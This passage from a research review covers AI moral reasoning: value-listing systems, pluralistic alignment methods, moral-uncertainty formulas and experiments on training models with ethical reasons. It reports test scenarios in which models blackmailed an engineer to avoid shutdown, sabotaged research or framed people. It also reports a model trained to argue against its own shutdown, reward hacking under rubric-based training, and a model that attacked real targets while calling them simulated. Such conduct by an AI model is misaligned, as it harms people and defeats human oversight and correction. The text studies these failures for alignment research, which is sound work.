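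The system makes a list by generating 100 candidates, dropping those with low relevance scores and removing near-duplicates. If the action is "reporting a colleague who took medicine for an uninsured relative", and the description includes the pharmacist's promise to report losses, the output might look like this, with invented scores and valence on a scale from −1 (opposes) to +1 (supports).

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Explanation |
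|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | 0.9 | +0.8 | Missing stock may leave patients without treatment. |
| Honesty | 0.8 | +0.9 | Silence would help to hide the loss. |
| Duty to keep a promise | 0.7 | +1.0 | She said she would report losses. |
| Loyalty | 0.8 | −0.9 | He trusts her, and a report could cost him his job. |
| Relative's right to health care | 0.6 | −0.6 | The medicine met a need that nobody else was meeting. |

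Kaleido's relevance score predicts whether GPT-4 would list an item for a given situation. In training, the relevant items were those GPT-4 had listed for that situation, and the irrelevant ones came from other situations. The score correlated only weakly, at 0.25 to 0.31, with the share of people who called an item relevant.

Annotators compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. The table shows how often they preferred Kaleido, in percent.

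| Version | Items per list | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Same model, longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
| Same model, shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |

GPT-4's lists had seven items on average. The small model beat its teacher, which is a good result, but the length of its lists probably explains part of it. Annotators rated the same model's lists as more accurate when looser settings made them longer, although listing more items should not make the items more accurate. The relevance filter does seem to help, since removing it left the lists just as long but cut the overall preference to 51.9 percent.

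A model that always looks for reasons on both sides may invent some. To check this, the researchers tested Kaleido on 20 extreme situations they had written, ten clearly good and ten clearly bad. It found no reasons against the good ones or in favor of the bad ones. Milder cases are harder. In one of the paper's examples, a driver honks ten times at someone who cut him off, and Kaleido lists a "duty to express displeasure" in his favor.

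### Training a model to present several views

Kaleido produces labelled lists, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice get a few paragraphs, and ordinary models draw on few values when they write them. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used Kaleido to extract the values from explanations that people and language models wrote for 1,618 Reddit dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 82 percent of all mentions in the models' explanations, compared with 35 percent in people's.

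Developers can aim for different kinds of pluralism in a model's answers. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes Overton pluralism, in which an answer presents the range of views people find defensible, from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer about as often as a population does. If 70 of 100 people would report the colleague, an Overton answer explains both positions, while a distributional model answers "report him" in about 70 of 100 attempts.

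Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to give Overton answers. Their reference views came from a cleaned version of ValuePrism. A program matched each view in an answer with at most one reference view, and the reward had three parts:

- up to 1.5 points for the share of reference views that the answer covered
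- up to 0.3 for how distinct its views were from one another
- up to 0.2 for correct formatting

On held-out ValuePrism situations, Qwen3 8B scored 47 out of 100 for matching the reference views after training, compared with 27 when it was simply asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 39. On political and social questions from another benchmark, training raised the model's coverage from 0.34 to 0.43, but GPT-5.4 reached 0.44. Some of the improvement over prompting therefore carried over to the second benchmark, but the lead over a much larger model did not. Fu and colleagues call the ValuePrism reference views human, but GPT-4 wrote them and people only checked them, so the trained model's lead on ValuePrism partly reflects practice at reproducing GPT-4's lists.

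Without the reward for distinctness, the model padded its answers, which kept getting longer during training while coverage stayed about the same. No part of the reward depended on whether a view was important or whether the answer helped anyone decide.

Training on varied labels, as with Delphi, already pushes a model toward distributional pluralism. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains for it deliberately, using many different people's answers to the same kinds of question, drawn from more than 40 sources. Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters then predicted how answers were distributed in seven unfamiliar datasets. In 21 comparisons with the same models before any fine-tuning, the trained models matched the actual distribution more closely in 10, equally well in 10 and less closely in one. The companies' own chat versions of these models matched it less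 closely than the untuned models in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

The seven datasets include film reviews and international opinion surveys but no hard moral dilemmas. The fine-tuned models also generally did worse than the chat versions on standard tests of ability.

Another approach is to train a separate model for each community. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, fine-tunes models on texts from different communities and uses another model to combine their answers, weighted if necessary by each community's share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that this approach assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, Modular Pluralism scored 39 on ValuePrism, the same as GPT-5.4.

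Prompting can also bring a model's moral judgments much closer to people's. For each Reddit dilemma, Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values according to how often commenters on that topic used them, and told the model to judge by those values. The average gap between the share of commenters and the share of model answers that called the behavior acceptable fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. However, these frequencies came from the same collection of comments as the test, so applying the method to a new community would require collecting its members' explanations first. A closer match to Reddit commenters also does not necessarily mean that the model judges better.

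### Leaving the weighing to the model

The simplest way to get a verdict from a list of moral considerations is to put the list in the prompt and ask the model for a verdict. This requires weighing the considerations against each other, which models do poorly. In *MoReBench*, the Gemini 2.5 models met 27 to 33 percent of the criteria for weighing, while five other model families met more than 43 percent.

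Longer thinking does not reliably help. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four reasoning models the same dilemmas in different formats, for example with the instructions moved or the possible answers reordered. Verdicts flipped 17 to 23 percent of the time. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared quick answers with longer reasoning in five families of recent models. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, and in all five families it changed the ethical framework that the model named more often than the verdict. GPT-5.5, for example, changed its verdict in 6 percent of scenarios and its framework in 11 percent. The study collected three answers per scenario in each mode, so some of these changes are probably noise. Still, if a model can change its stated framework and keep its verdict, the framework probably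 did not determine the verdict.

### Fitting the weights

Another option is to do the weighing with explicit numbers. Kaleido can turn its list into a verdict on an action $a$ by adding up

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a)\, V(v \mid a),$$

where $R$ is the relevance of consideration $v$ and $V(v \mid a)$ its valence. In the pharmacist's table the total is $0.72 + 0.72 + 0.70 - 0.72 - 0.36 = 1.06$, which favors reporting. Anyone can see where the number comes from, and a user who thinks loyalty should not count can set its weight to zero.

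The sum has two serious faults. It weights considerations by relevance rather than importance, so a minor one that obviously applies can outweigh a grave one that applies less obviously. The total also depends on how finely the list divides the considerations. If the system had added friendship (relevance 0.8, valence −0.9) and compassion for the colleague (0.6, −0.7), the total would have fallen to −0.08 and the verdict would have flipped, although friendship adds almost nothing to loyalty. Kaleido removes items with similar wording or meaning, but overlapping considerations can still remain.

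Without training on verdicts, this rule was right on 78 percent of ETHICS cases and 75 percent of Moral Stories cases, where guessing gets about 50. On Social Chemistry 101 it reached 48 percent, barely above the 47 percent for always giving the most common answer. Fitting a small regression to human labels raised the Social Chemistry score to 63 percent but hardly changed the ETHICS score. Delphi, which was trained on all three datasets, scored higher on each, at 78 to 87 percent.

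Researchers can also fit weights directly to people's choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a separate model to each participant's judgments about which patient should receive a kidney. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on the same question, warns that a weighted sum is easy to read but may not match how people decide. A sum counts each feature independently, but for the pharmacist, the colleague's good motive might count for a lot if no patient went short and very little if someone did. *AllotNet* (2026) recovers the weights of seven moral criteria from votes on humanitarian aid, but its validation used artificial voters with preset preferences. This test shows that the method can recover weights that exist, but it doesn't show that real voters have them.

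Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, used no human judgments at all and fitted weights to the agreement among language models. Each model scored 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 to 1 for how acceptable the behavior was under each of the five headings of ETHICS, such as deontology. The method assumes that the behavior in each case either is or is not acceptable under that heading. It estimates how each model's scores spread out in acceptable cases ($f^1_m$) and in unacceptable ones ($f^0_m$), and then computes the probability that the behavior is acceptable given all the scores $a_m$:

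$$\gamma = \frac{\pi_1 \prod_m f^1_m(a_m)}{\pi_1 \prod_m f^1_m(a_m) + \pi_0 \prod_m f^0_m(a_m)},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the starting probabilities of the two possibilities. It uses these results to re-estimate the spreads, and repeats until the numbers settle.

The method weights the same score differently depending on which model gave it. Based on the published estimates, a score of 0.55 from GPT-3.5, which usually gives low scores to behavior the group rejects, multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by about 4.7, while the same score from GPT-4o-mini multiplies them by only 1.2. This keeps a model with uninformative scores from distorting the result much. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, the other models' agreement with the consensus barely changed, whereas it dropped sharply under simple averaging.

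They then tried to bring Llama 2 13B, the model furthest from the consensus, closer to it by adjusting the numbers it uses to represent words such as "deontology". Its agreement with the group, measured by F1, rose from 38 to 59 on deontology and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism. With a fifth model in the group, the deontology gain shrank to 6 points. In a group of four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, the method reduced the adjusted model's agreement. The gains are also less convincing because the researchers retested the model on the same dilemmas and trained a small output layer along with the word representations.

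More seriously, the method treats agreement as reliability. If three models share a prejudice and the fourth does not, the method rates the fourth as unreliable and gives it less influence. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence and do not claim correctness. Their method also combines several models' opinions under one theory at a time, so it does not resolve conflicts between the consensus under deontology and the consensus under utilitarianism.

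### Weighting theories by how much one believes them

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have an answer to that conflict. A credence is a degree of belief, and the choiceworthiness of an action under a theory is how strongly the theory favors it. The best-known proposal is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i\, v_i(a),$$

where $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $v_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $a$ under that theory. The formula treats uncertainty about morality the way decision theory treats uncertainty about facts.

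Suppose the pharmacist is choosing between reporting her colleague today and talking to him first. The credences and scores in this table are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Report today | Talk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | 2 | 6 |
| Deontology | 0.35 | 8 | 4 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.25 | 4 | 7 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4.60 | 5.55 |
| With deontology's scores doubled | | 7.40 | 6.95 |

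Reporting today scores $0.40 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 = 4.60$ and talking first scores 5.55, so by this formula she should talk first. If deontology's scores are doubled to 16 and 8, deontology still favors reporting by the same ratio, but reporting today now has the higher total. Deontology doesn't determine whether 8 or 16 is the right number, because units of duty can't be converted into units of welfare.

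The problem is worse when, under one theory, most choices are enormously important. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One holds a collapsed person, and the other has an even chance of holding four people. Under utilitarianism, going to the first room scores −2 and going to the second scores −1, so the second is slightly better. Under the robot's version of deontology, which makes saving the visible victim a near-absolute duty, the scores are −1,000 and −10,000. If the robot has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism and one percent in deontology, the expected values are −11.98 and −100.99, so it goes to the first room. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with so little credence determines the choice.

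One reply is to rescale every theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. With only two options, this becomes a vote weighted by credence, and talking first wins by 0.65 to 0.35. But adding an option that every theory ranks last, such as falsifying the stock records, raises the scores of the options that used to score 0, which can change which option wins. Szabo and colleagues object that rescaling also discards real differences in stakes, such as the difference between an absolute ban on torture and a mild preference.

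Szabo and colleagues propose ranking actions by their median score instead, which is the middle score once the theories are ordered by score and weighted by credence. In the pharmacist's case, talking first has a median of 6 and reporting today has 4. After the doubling, the medians are 7 and 4, so talking first still ranks higher. They also propose trimming the most extreme scores before averaging, and they prove that the median is never fanatical in their sense. However, the median ignores how extreme an objection is. If deontologists regarded talking first as a catastrophe, and the pharmacist gave their theory 35 percent credence, talking first would still have the higher median. Ranking by the median also still involves comparing a 4 from virtue ethics with a 6 from utilitarianism, so it too needs a shared scale, as they acknowledge.

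Applying the formula to language models adds another difficulty. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which combines models built on separate theories, notes that a model's probability for a label is not a choiceworthiness score. For example, a model may assign a 99 percent probability to "wrong" for taking a hospital pen and 60 percent for reporting a friend, even though taking the pen matters less.

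Somebody also has to choose the credences. Szabo and colleagues base them on how widely a society supports each theory, which again raises the objection to treating a poll as a moral judgment. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) fixes the credences in advance, while *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets them change with the circumstances.

### Does a longer list lead to a better decision?

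*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether listing moral considerations improves a model's decisions. The study gave six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, 100 moral scenarios in four ways. When the models reasoned in set steps and could draw on any ethical theory, they matched the human labels 60.8 percent of the time. Restricting them to one theory cut this to 53.4 percent. Without the steps, they matched the labels about 54 percent of the time, whether or not they had to use one theory.

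This suggests that access to several theories helps when a model works through a case in order. But the single-theory score is an average over five theories, including some that suit a given question badly, so the experiment did not compare free choice with the best single theory for each question. In a larger test of three models by Huang and colleagues, however, answers that relied mainly on one theory at every step were right slightly more often (63.8 percent) than answers that switched theories at every step (61.8 percent). The gap was 6.7 points for GPT-5, but for Llama 3.3 70B the answers that switched theories did better.

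None of these experiments varied the list itself. The annotators who preferred Kaleido's longer lists did not have to use them to make a decision. Users may also be poor at noticing when a list is incomplete, since in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) people who checked moral reasoning detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented claims.

A proper test would use cases where ethicists agree that one fact changes the right answer. Suppose they agree that the pharmacist may give her colleague a day to come forward, unless two patients have already left without their prescriptions. Researchers would give the same model the case with four lists of considerations: one that leaves out the patients, one that includes them, one that includes them and states loyalty in three different ways, and one that adds something irrelevant, such as the colleague's taste in music. If the model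 weighs considerations properly, its verdict should change when the patients are on the list, but not when loyalty is restated or an irrelevant fact is added.

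## Does training on reasons work better than training on correct behaviour?

A model can list every relevant consideration and still act badly once it has tools and a goal to pursue. When Anthropic tested ways to prevent this in Claude, training on examples with explicit ethical reasoning worked far better than training on examples that showed only the right action. Outside researchers have reproduced parts of this result with open models, but it is unclear whether the trained models reason better about ethics or have taken on a more cautious character.

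### Tests that tempt a model to misbehave

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models in three invented workplace situations where the model could reach its goal by unethical means. In the best-known one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can then threaten to expose the affair. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is how often the model takes the unethical option, averaged over the three situations.

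Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in a test scenario up to 96 percent of the time. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation, the models fell back on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

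Most of the experiments further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. All of these models had finished training on internet text before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the text could not have described the tests.

### Right conduct, with and without reasons

The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests. A judge model then selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This cut the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent, although every example showed behavior that would pass the tests.

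They then changed how the model wrote the transcripts by adding a paragraph to its instructions that told it, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted this paragraph before training, so the model was trained only on the answers. These answers discussed ethics and values more, and training on those produced with the best version of the paragraph lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

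| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Situations like the tests, selected for right conduct | 30 million | 15 |
| Situations like the tests, with fuller ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The first set of transcripts also contained reasons, so the experiment compared brief ethical reasoning with fuller ethical reasoning. In a published example from that set, an agent that inspects fishing vessels explains at length why a rival system is dangerous, then refuses to sabotage it because this "would compromise my integrity". In the example written with the extra paragraph, the agent spends most of its answer on its obligations, such as not falsifying records, and on the proper channels for complaining about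 an unfair rule.

The researchers also tried several paragraphs and reported the best one's score on the same tests, so 3 percent is a little optimistic. But the gap between 15 and 3 percent is probably too large for this to explain much of it.

Another experiment suggests why selecting training data for good conduct may do so little. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on records of tool use that included harmful actions, which made the model leak confidential information more often in tests of this kind. Filtering out the harmful actions first did not meaningfully reduce the problem. The rest of the text seems to have had a similar effect on the model, which a filter that checks only actions would miss.

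### Training on advice

Examples that closely resemble a test can teach a model to pass it without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a number, because the choice depends on facts about the grid and belongs to the people responsible for it. It suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps by itself and looks for ways to speed up human approval.

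The standard for good advice was Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behavior that the company wants Claude to have. Claude Sonnet 4 did most of the writing, in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different questions can address.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem where a good deal is at stake.
3. Draft the user's question.
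4. Review the question and improve it, for example by making it sound more like something a person would type.
5. Answer the question under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the misalignment rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of situations like the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

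The researchers then left out one step at a time to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the rate was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

This second result complicates the claim that reasons are what matters. Step 5 answers are already written under an instruction to follow the constitution, and such advice normally includes reasons. If the pharmacist asked how to word the stock report so that nobody notices the missing medicine, a step 5 answer might refuse because a false count is dishonest and could leave patients short. The rewrite might add that wanting to protect a friend is understandable, and offer to help her plan what to say to him. Such a rewrite changes the reasons, the tone and the options offered, and the experiment does not show which change made the difference.

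### Teaching the constitution through documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution more directly. They had Claude write documents about how Claude should think and behave, in the style of internet text such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They trained a base model on these before fine-tuning it on ordinary conversations. Training on documents taught the constitution's contents better than training on the same material turned into questions and answers.

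Some of the documents were fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None was specifically about blackmail, and many described difficult everyday conversations in which the AI sets a boundary or copes with criticism. The narrator describes the AI's thoughts, so a story can include the reasons for an action as well as the action. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

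Training on a large mix of documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This result cannot be compared directly with the results for advice, because the experiment measured only blackmail and started from a different model. The method also needs far more text. In an appendix, a mix of over 300 million tokens, about a hundred times the size of the advice dataset, lowered the rate from over 60 to 25 percent.

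A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. The researchers report that models that knew more of it also blackmailed less, which suggests otherwise. But training on larger sets of documents reduced blackmail and presumably also taught the models more about the constitution, so the correlation does not show that this knowledge changed their behaviour.

### Outside replications

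Outside tests have used open models and much less data. LASR Callum, a non-profit group, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and 291 difficult-advice conversations, which made up a fifth of the text. On 78 agent scenarios in areas such as healthcare, finance and hiring, the misalignment rate fell from 37.2 to 19.2 percent, according to the model's description on the site of the software company FriendliAI. The model went from a violation to safe conduct in 15 scenarios and from safe conduct to a violation in one.

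This is encouraging for so little data, and the scenarios came from a benchmark that Anthropic had not designed. However, the group compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, and fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions alone might have helped too. The group also ran each scenario only once. It planned to test whether the effect grows with the amount of advice, using versions with half and twice as much, but had not yet done so.

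In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the general idea on something much simpler than ethics. They trained Qwen3 4B to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then checked whether it did the same with other questions, such as what gift to buy. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3 percent of these answers. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5 percent.

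But a sentence unrelated to boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5 percent. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why any of them worked. So some of the benefit of adding reasons may come from adding text, whatever it says. Kutasov and colleagues could have tested this by adding equally long passages about something other than ethics, but they did not.

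A second experiment came closer to such a test. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5 4B on everyday advice that took animal suffering into account. In one version the answers explained this concern, while in another they made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the explanations showed more concern for animals on new questions. However, a judge model scored how much concern each answer expressed, so a model that had learned to talk about animal suffering would score well even if its recommendations stayed the same.

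When a model was trained to argue against its own shutdown, the version with the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect. Reasons therefore seem to strengthen whatever behavior they accompany, good or bad.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger found almost no benefit from reasons. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on three constitutions containing the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and one derived them from loyalty to America. The resulting models differed little in honesty, misconduct or ability. The third constitution told the model to avoid causing serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. This is a poor test of whether moral reasons help, because that reason doesn't concern the people who would be harmed. Khursheed and colleagues note that Li and colleagues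 did find a benefit in earlier research, where explaining the values behind a set of rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them.

### Does the improvement survive further training?

Developers usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which could undo its effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on constitutional documents, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behavior. The versions that started out better stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in showing admirable behavior.

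This is a fairly easy test, because the later training rewarded the same sort of conduct as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

Later training unrelated to ethics can also weaken the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy took two Qwen3 32B models that Li and colleagues had trained to behave better in agent scenarios and fine-tuned them further on harmless, unrelated examples. The model trained only on example answers lost up to 88 percent of its improvement, while the one first trained on documents lost up to 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference supports Anthropic's use of documents.

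OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported less encouraging results for training on documents. The researchers trained one model, similar in size to o4-mini, on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. After further training in maths, coding and reasoning, the two models scored alike on most tests of conduct in conversations, and the model trained on bad examples did better on one. Good examples did clearly help on the blackmail test, so Anthropic's best-known measure may be unusually favorable to this method.

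Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of documents about a constitution, and gave its models no safety training afterwards. Anthropic found that its documents and later training worked well together.

Training on documents also has limits when later training rewards bad conduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as a harmless way to help developers find those flaws. The documents were meant to keep a model that later learned to cheat from misbehaving in other ways, but they did not.

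### Better ethical reasoning or a firmer character?

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not only correct answers. The best evidence is that practice in advising other people changed how the model itself acted. In a published excerpt from the blackmail test, the trained model compares five options. It rejects blackmail as manipulation, rejects reporting the affair to management because gossip has no bearing on a technical decision, and decides to comply. In the same situation, a model without this training concludes that blackmail is an ethical gray area and that the stakes are high. The researchers selected these examples, but the first contains an argument that a thoughtful person might make.

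Other results fit a change of character better. The AI's name should not affect a moral argument, but Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude. The stories about setting boundaries and coping with criticism reduced blackmail even though they taught little about resolving dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of tools that the model never needed to ordinary safety conversations. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agent tests during reinforcement learning. The descriptions contained no moral reasons, so they probably helped the model treat agent tasks as situations where its usual standards apply.

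Besides asking for good reasoning, the paragraph that produced the best transcripts told the model to prioritize operating openly within society's rules, to argue against any rule it found unjust, and to leave the final decision to humans. A model trained on the resulting answers could learn to defer without learning to weigh moral considerations.

The three main tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model that always follows the rules and defers to people would pass them all. A harder test would need a case where following instructions is wrong. In Libert and colleagues' simulated chemical leak, a model that had learned only to defer would wait for legal review. One that had learned to weigh reasons might still not override its instructions, but it should at least tell someone that people are in danger. Another test could instruct a model that runs the hospital's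 stock system to ignore small losses, then have it discover that two patients went home without their medicine.

Results from OpenAI favor the character explanation, or at least show that neither constitutional documents nor worked examples of reasoning are necessary. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on good conduct into a model's ordinary training, rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and the ability to explain one's thinking. The model beat a comparison model, trained with the same amount of computation, on 44 of 53 benchmarks for deception, cheating, harmful advice and similar problems. Training only on conversations about health also improved conduct in other areas.

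So rewarding good conduct can work well if the conduct is varied enough. The experiment doesn't show that reasons are unimportant, because the rewarded traits included explaining one's thinking, and none of the training graded the quality of moral arguments. Training on single-theory constitutions can also have a wide effect. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), models trained on constitutions written from particular ethical perspectives improved even in categories of harm left out of the training data.

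### How much can the tests show now?

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weaker evidence for training on reasons than it seems. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests, and it changed much else between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, including the training data and rewards. Newer models may also have read about the scenarios, which have been public since 2025.

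The published scenarios are no longer much use for telling models apart. Cooper and Velásquez ran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage 48 times on four models, comparing two prompts, and saw no blackmail or espionage with either. They conclude that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

Anthropic also designed the tests, the constitution and the training, and most of its experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may work differently elsewhere and that they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations they did not test. Khursheed and colleagues cite a later incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated. One incident does not show that the training failed, but the blackmail test does not cover this kind of failure.

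### Reasons that the user does not see

In Anthropic's experiments, the "reasons" are explanations that the model writes for the user. The researchers had turned off the models' thinking traces. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, instead trains a model's thinking traces, teaching it to recall a written policy and reason over it before answering.

Khursheed and colleagues used a version of this method. They put a constitution in the model's instructions, asked the model to consider it while thinking, and kept only the examples whose thinking and answers were both consistent with it. They then removed the constitution from these examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so that it had to supply the rules itself. Neither they nor Kutasov and colleagues compared this with training on explanations alone, so it is unclear which works better. A policy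 also specifies which rule applies, whereas the pharmacist faces several good rules that conflict.

Khursheed and colleagues then tried to undo the training by using reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 rounds, the original GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests of this kind, and the trained models gave them to 60 percent. After 120 rounds, the difference had nearly vanished.

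The trained models differed more in what they wrote before answering. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, their thinking included an argument that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model's thinking included such an argument in 34 percent of its harmful answers after the same reinforcement learning, and often gave no justification. The earlier training seems to have left the models with a habit of checking their rules that persisted after they stopped obeying them.

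## Can reinforcement learning reward good moral argument?

OpenAI's experiment rewarded good conduct but didn't grade the quality of moral arguments. To reward the argument, researchers need a way to score it. This is easy in maths, where *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on competition problems, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it isn't. No such rule exists for the pharmacist's dilemma, so researchers rely on a judge model.

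In one design the judge applies a rubric written for each dilemma, and in another the model compares its own answers with one another. (*MoralReason* (2025) has a narrower aim and rewards a model for following an assigned theory.) Whichever design they choose, the judge's score $J$ for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ mixes several things. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

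$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is whatever the judge favors for bad reasons, such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Training raises $J$. Reward hacking occurs when it does so by raising $B$ while the real quality stays the same or falls.

### Training on expert rubrics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned *MoReBench*'s rubrics into a reward. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $j_i$ is 1 when the judge decides that the answer meets it, the reward is

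$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i| j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Take the answer to the pharmacist that met 6 of 8 positive points and avoided the one negative criterion. It earns 0.75. If it had also advised her to alter the stock records, it would earn −0.25. A blank page earns 0, whereas *MoReBench*'s own formula gives it some credit. Fewer than one in ten of the criteria are negative, so dividing by their total separately makes harmful advice much more expensive.

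Using GPT-5 to grade every answer during training would have cost too much. Zhang and colleagues instead collected answers in varied styles from several models, had GPT-5 grade them, and fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters to reproduce the grades. On a validation set, this judge agreed with GPT-5 87.07 percent of the time on general dilemmas, but a rather poor 69.21 percent of the time on cases that test reasoning under a named theory. The reward therefore only approximates GPT-5's grades, which are themselves an imperfect substitute for the experts' grades. In *MoReBench*'s comparison with human graders, GPT-5's lowest F1 score was 77.

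### GRPO, DAPO and FlowRL

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which kind of reinforcement learning suits moral questions. Most methods search for the answers with the highest reward. Since moral dilemmas often have several defensible answers, the researchers expected a method that preserves variety to do better.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a standard reward-maximising method. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and the method scores each relative to the rest:

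$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

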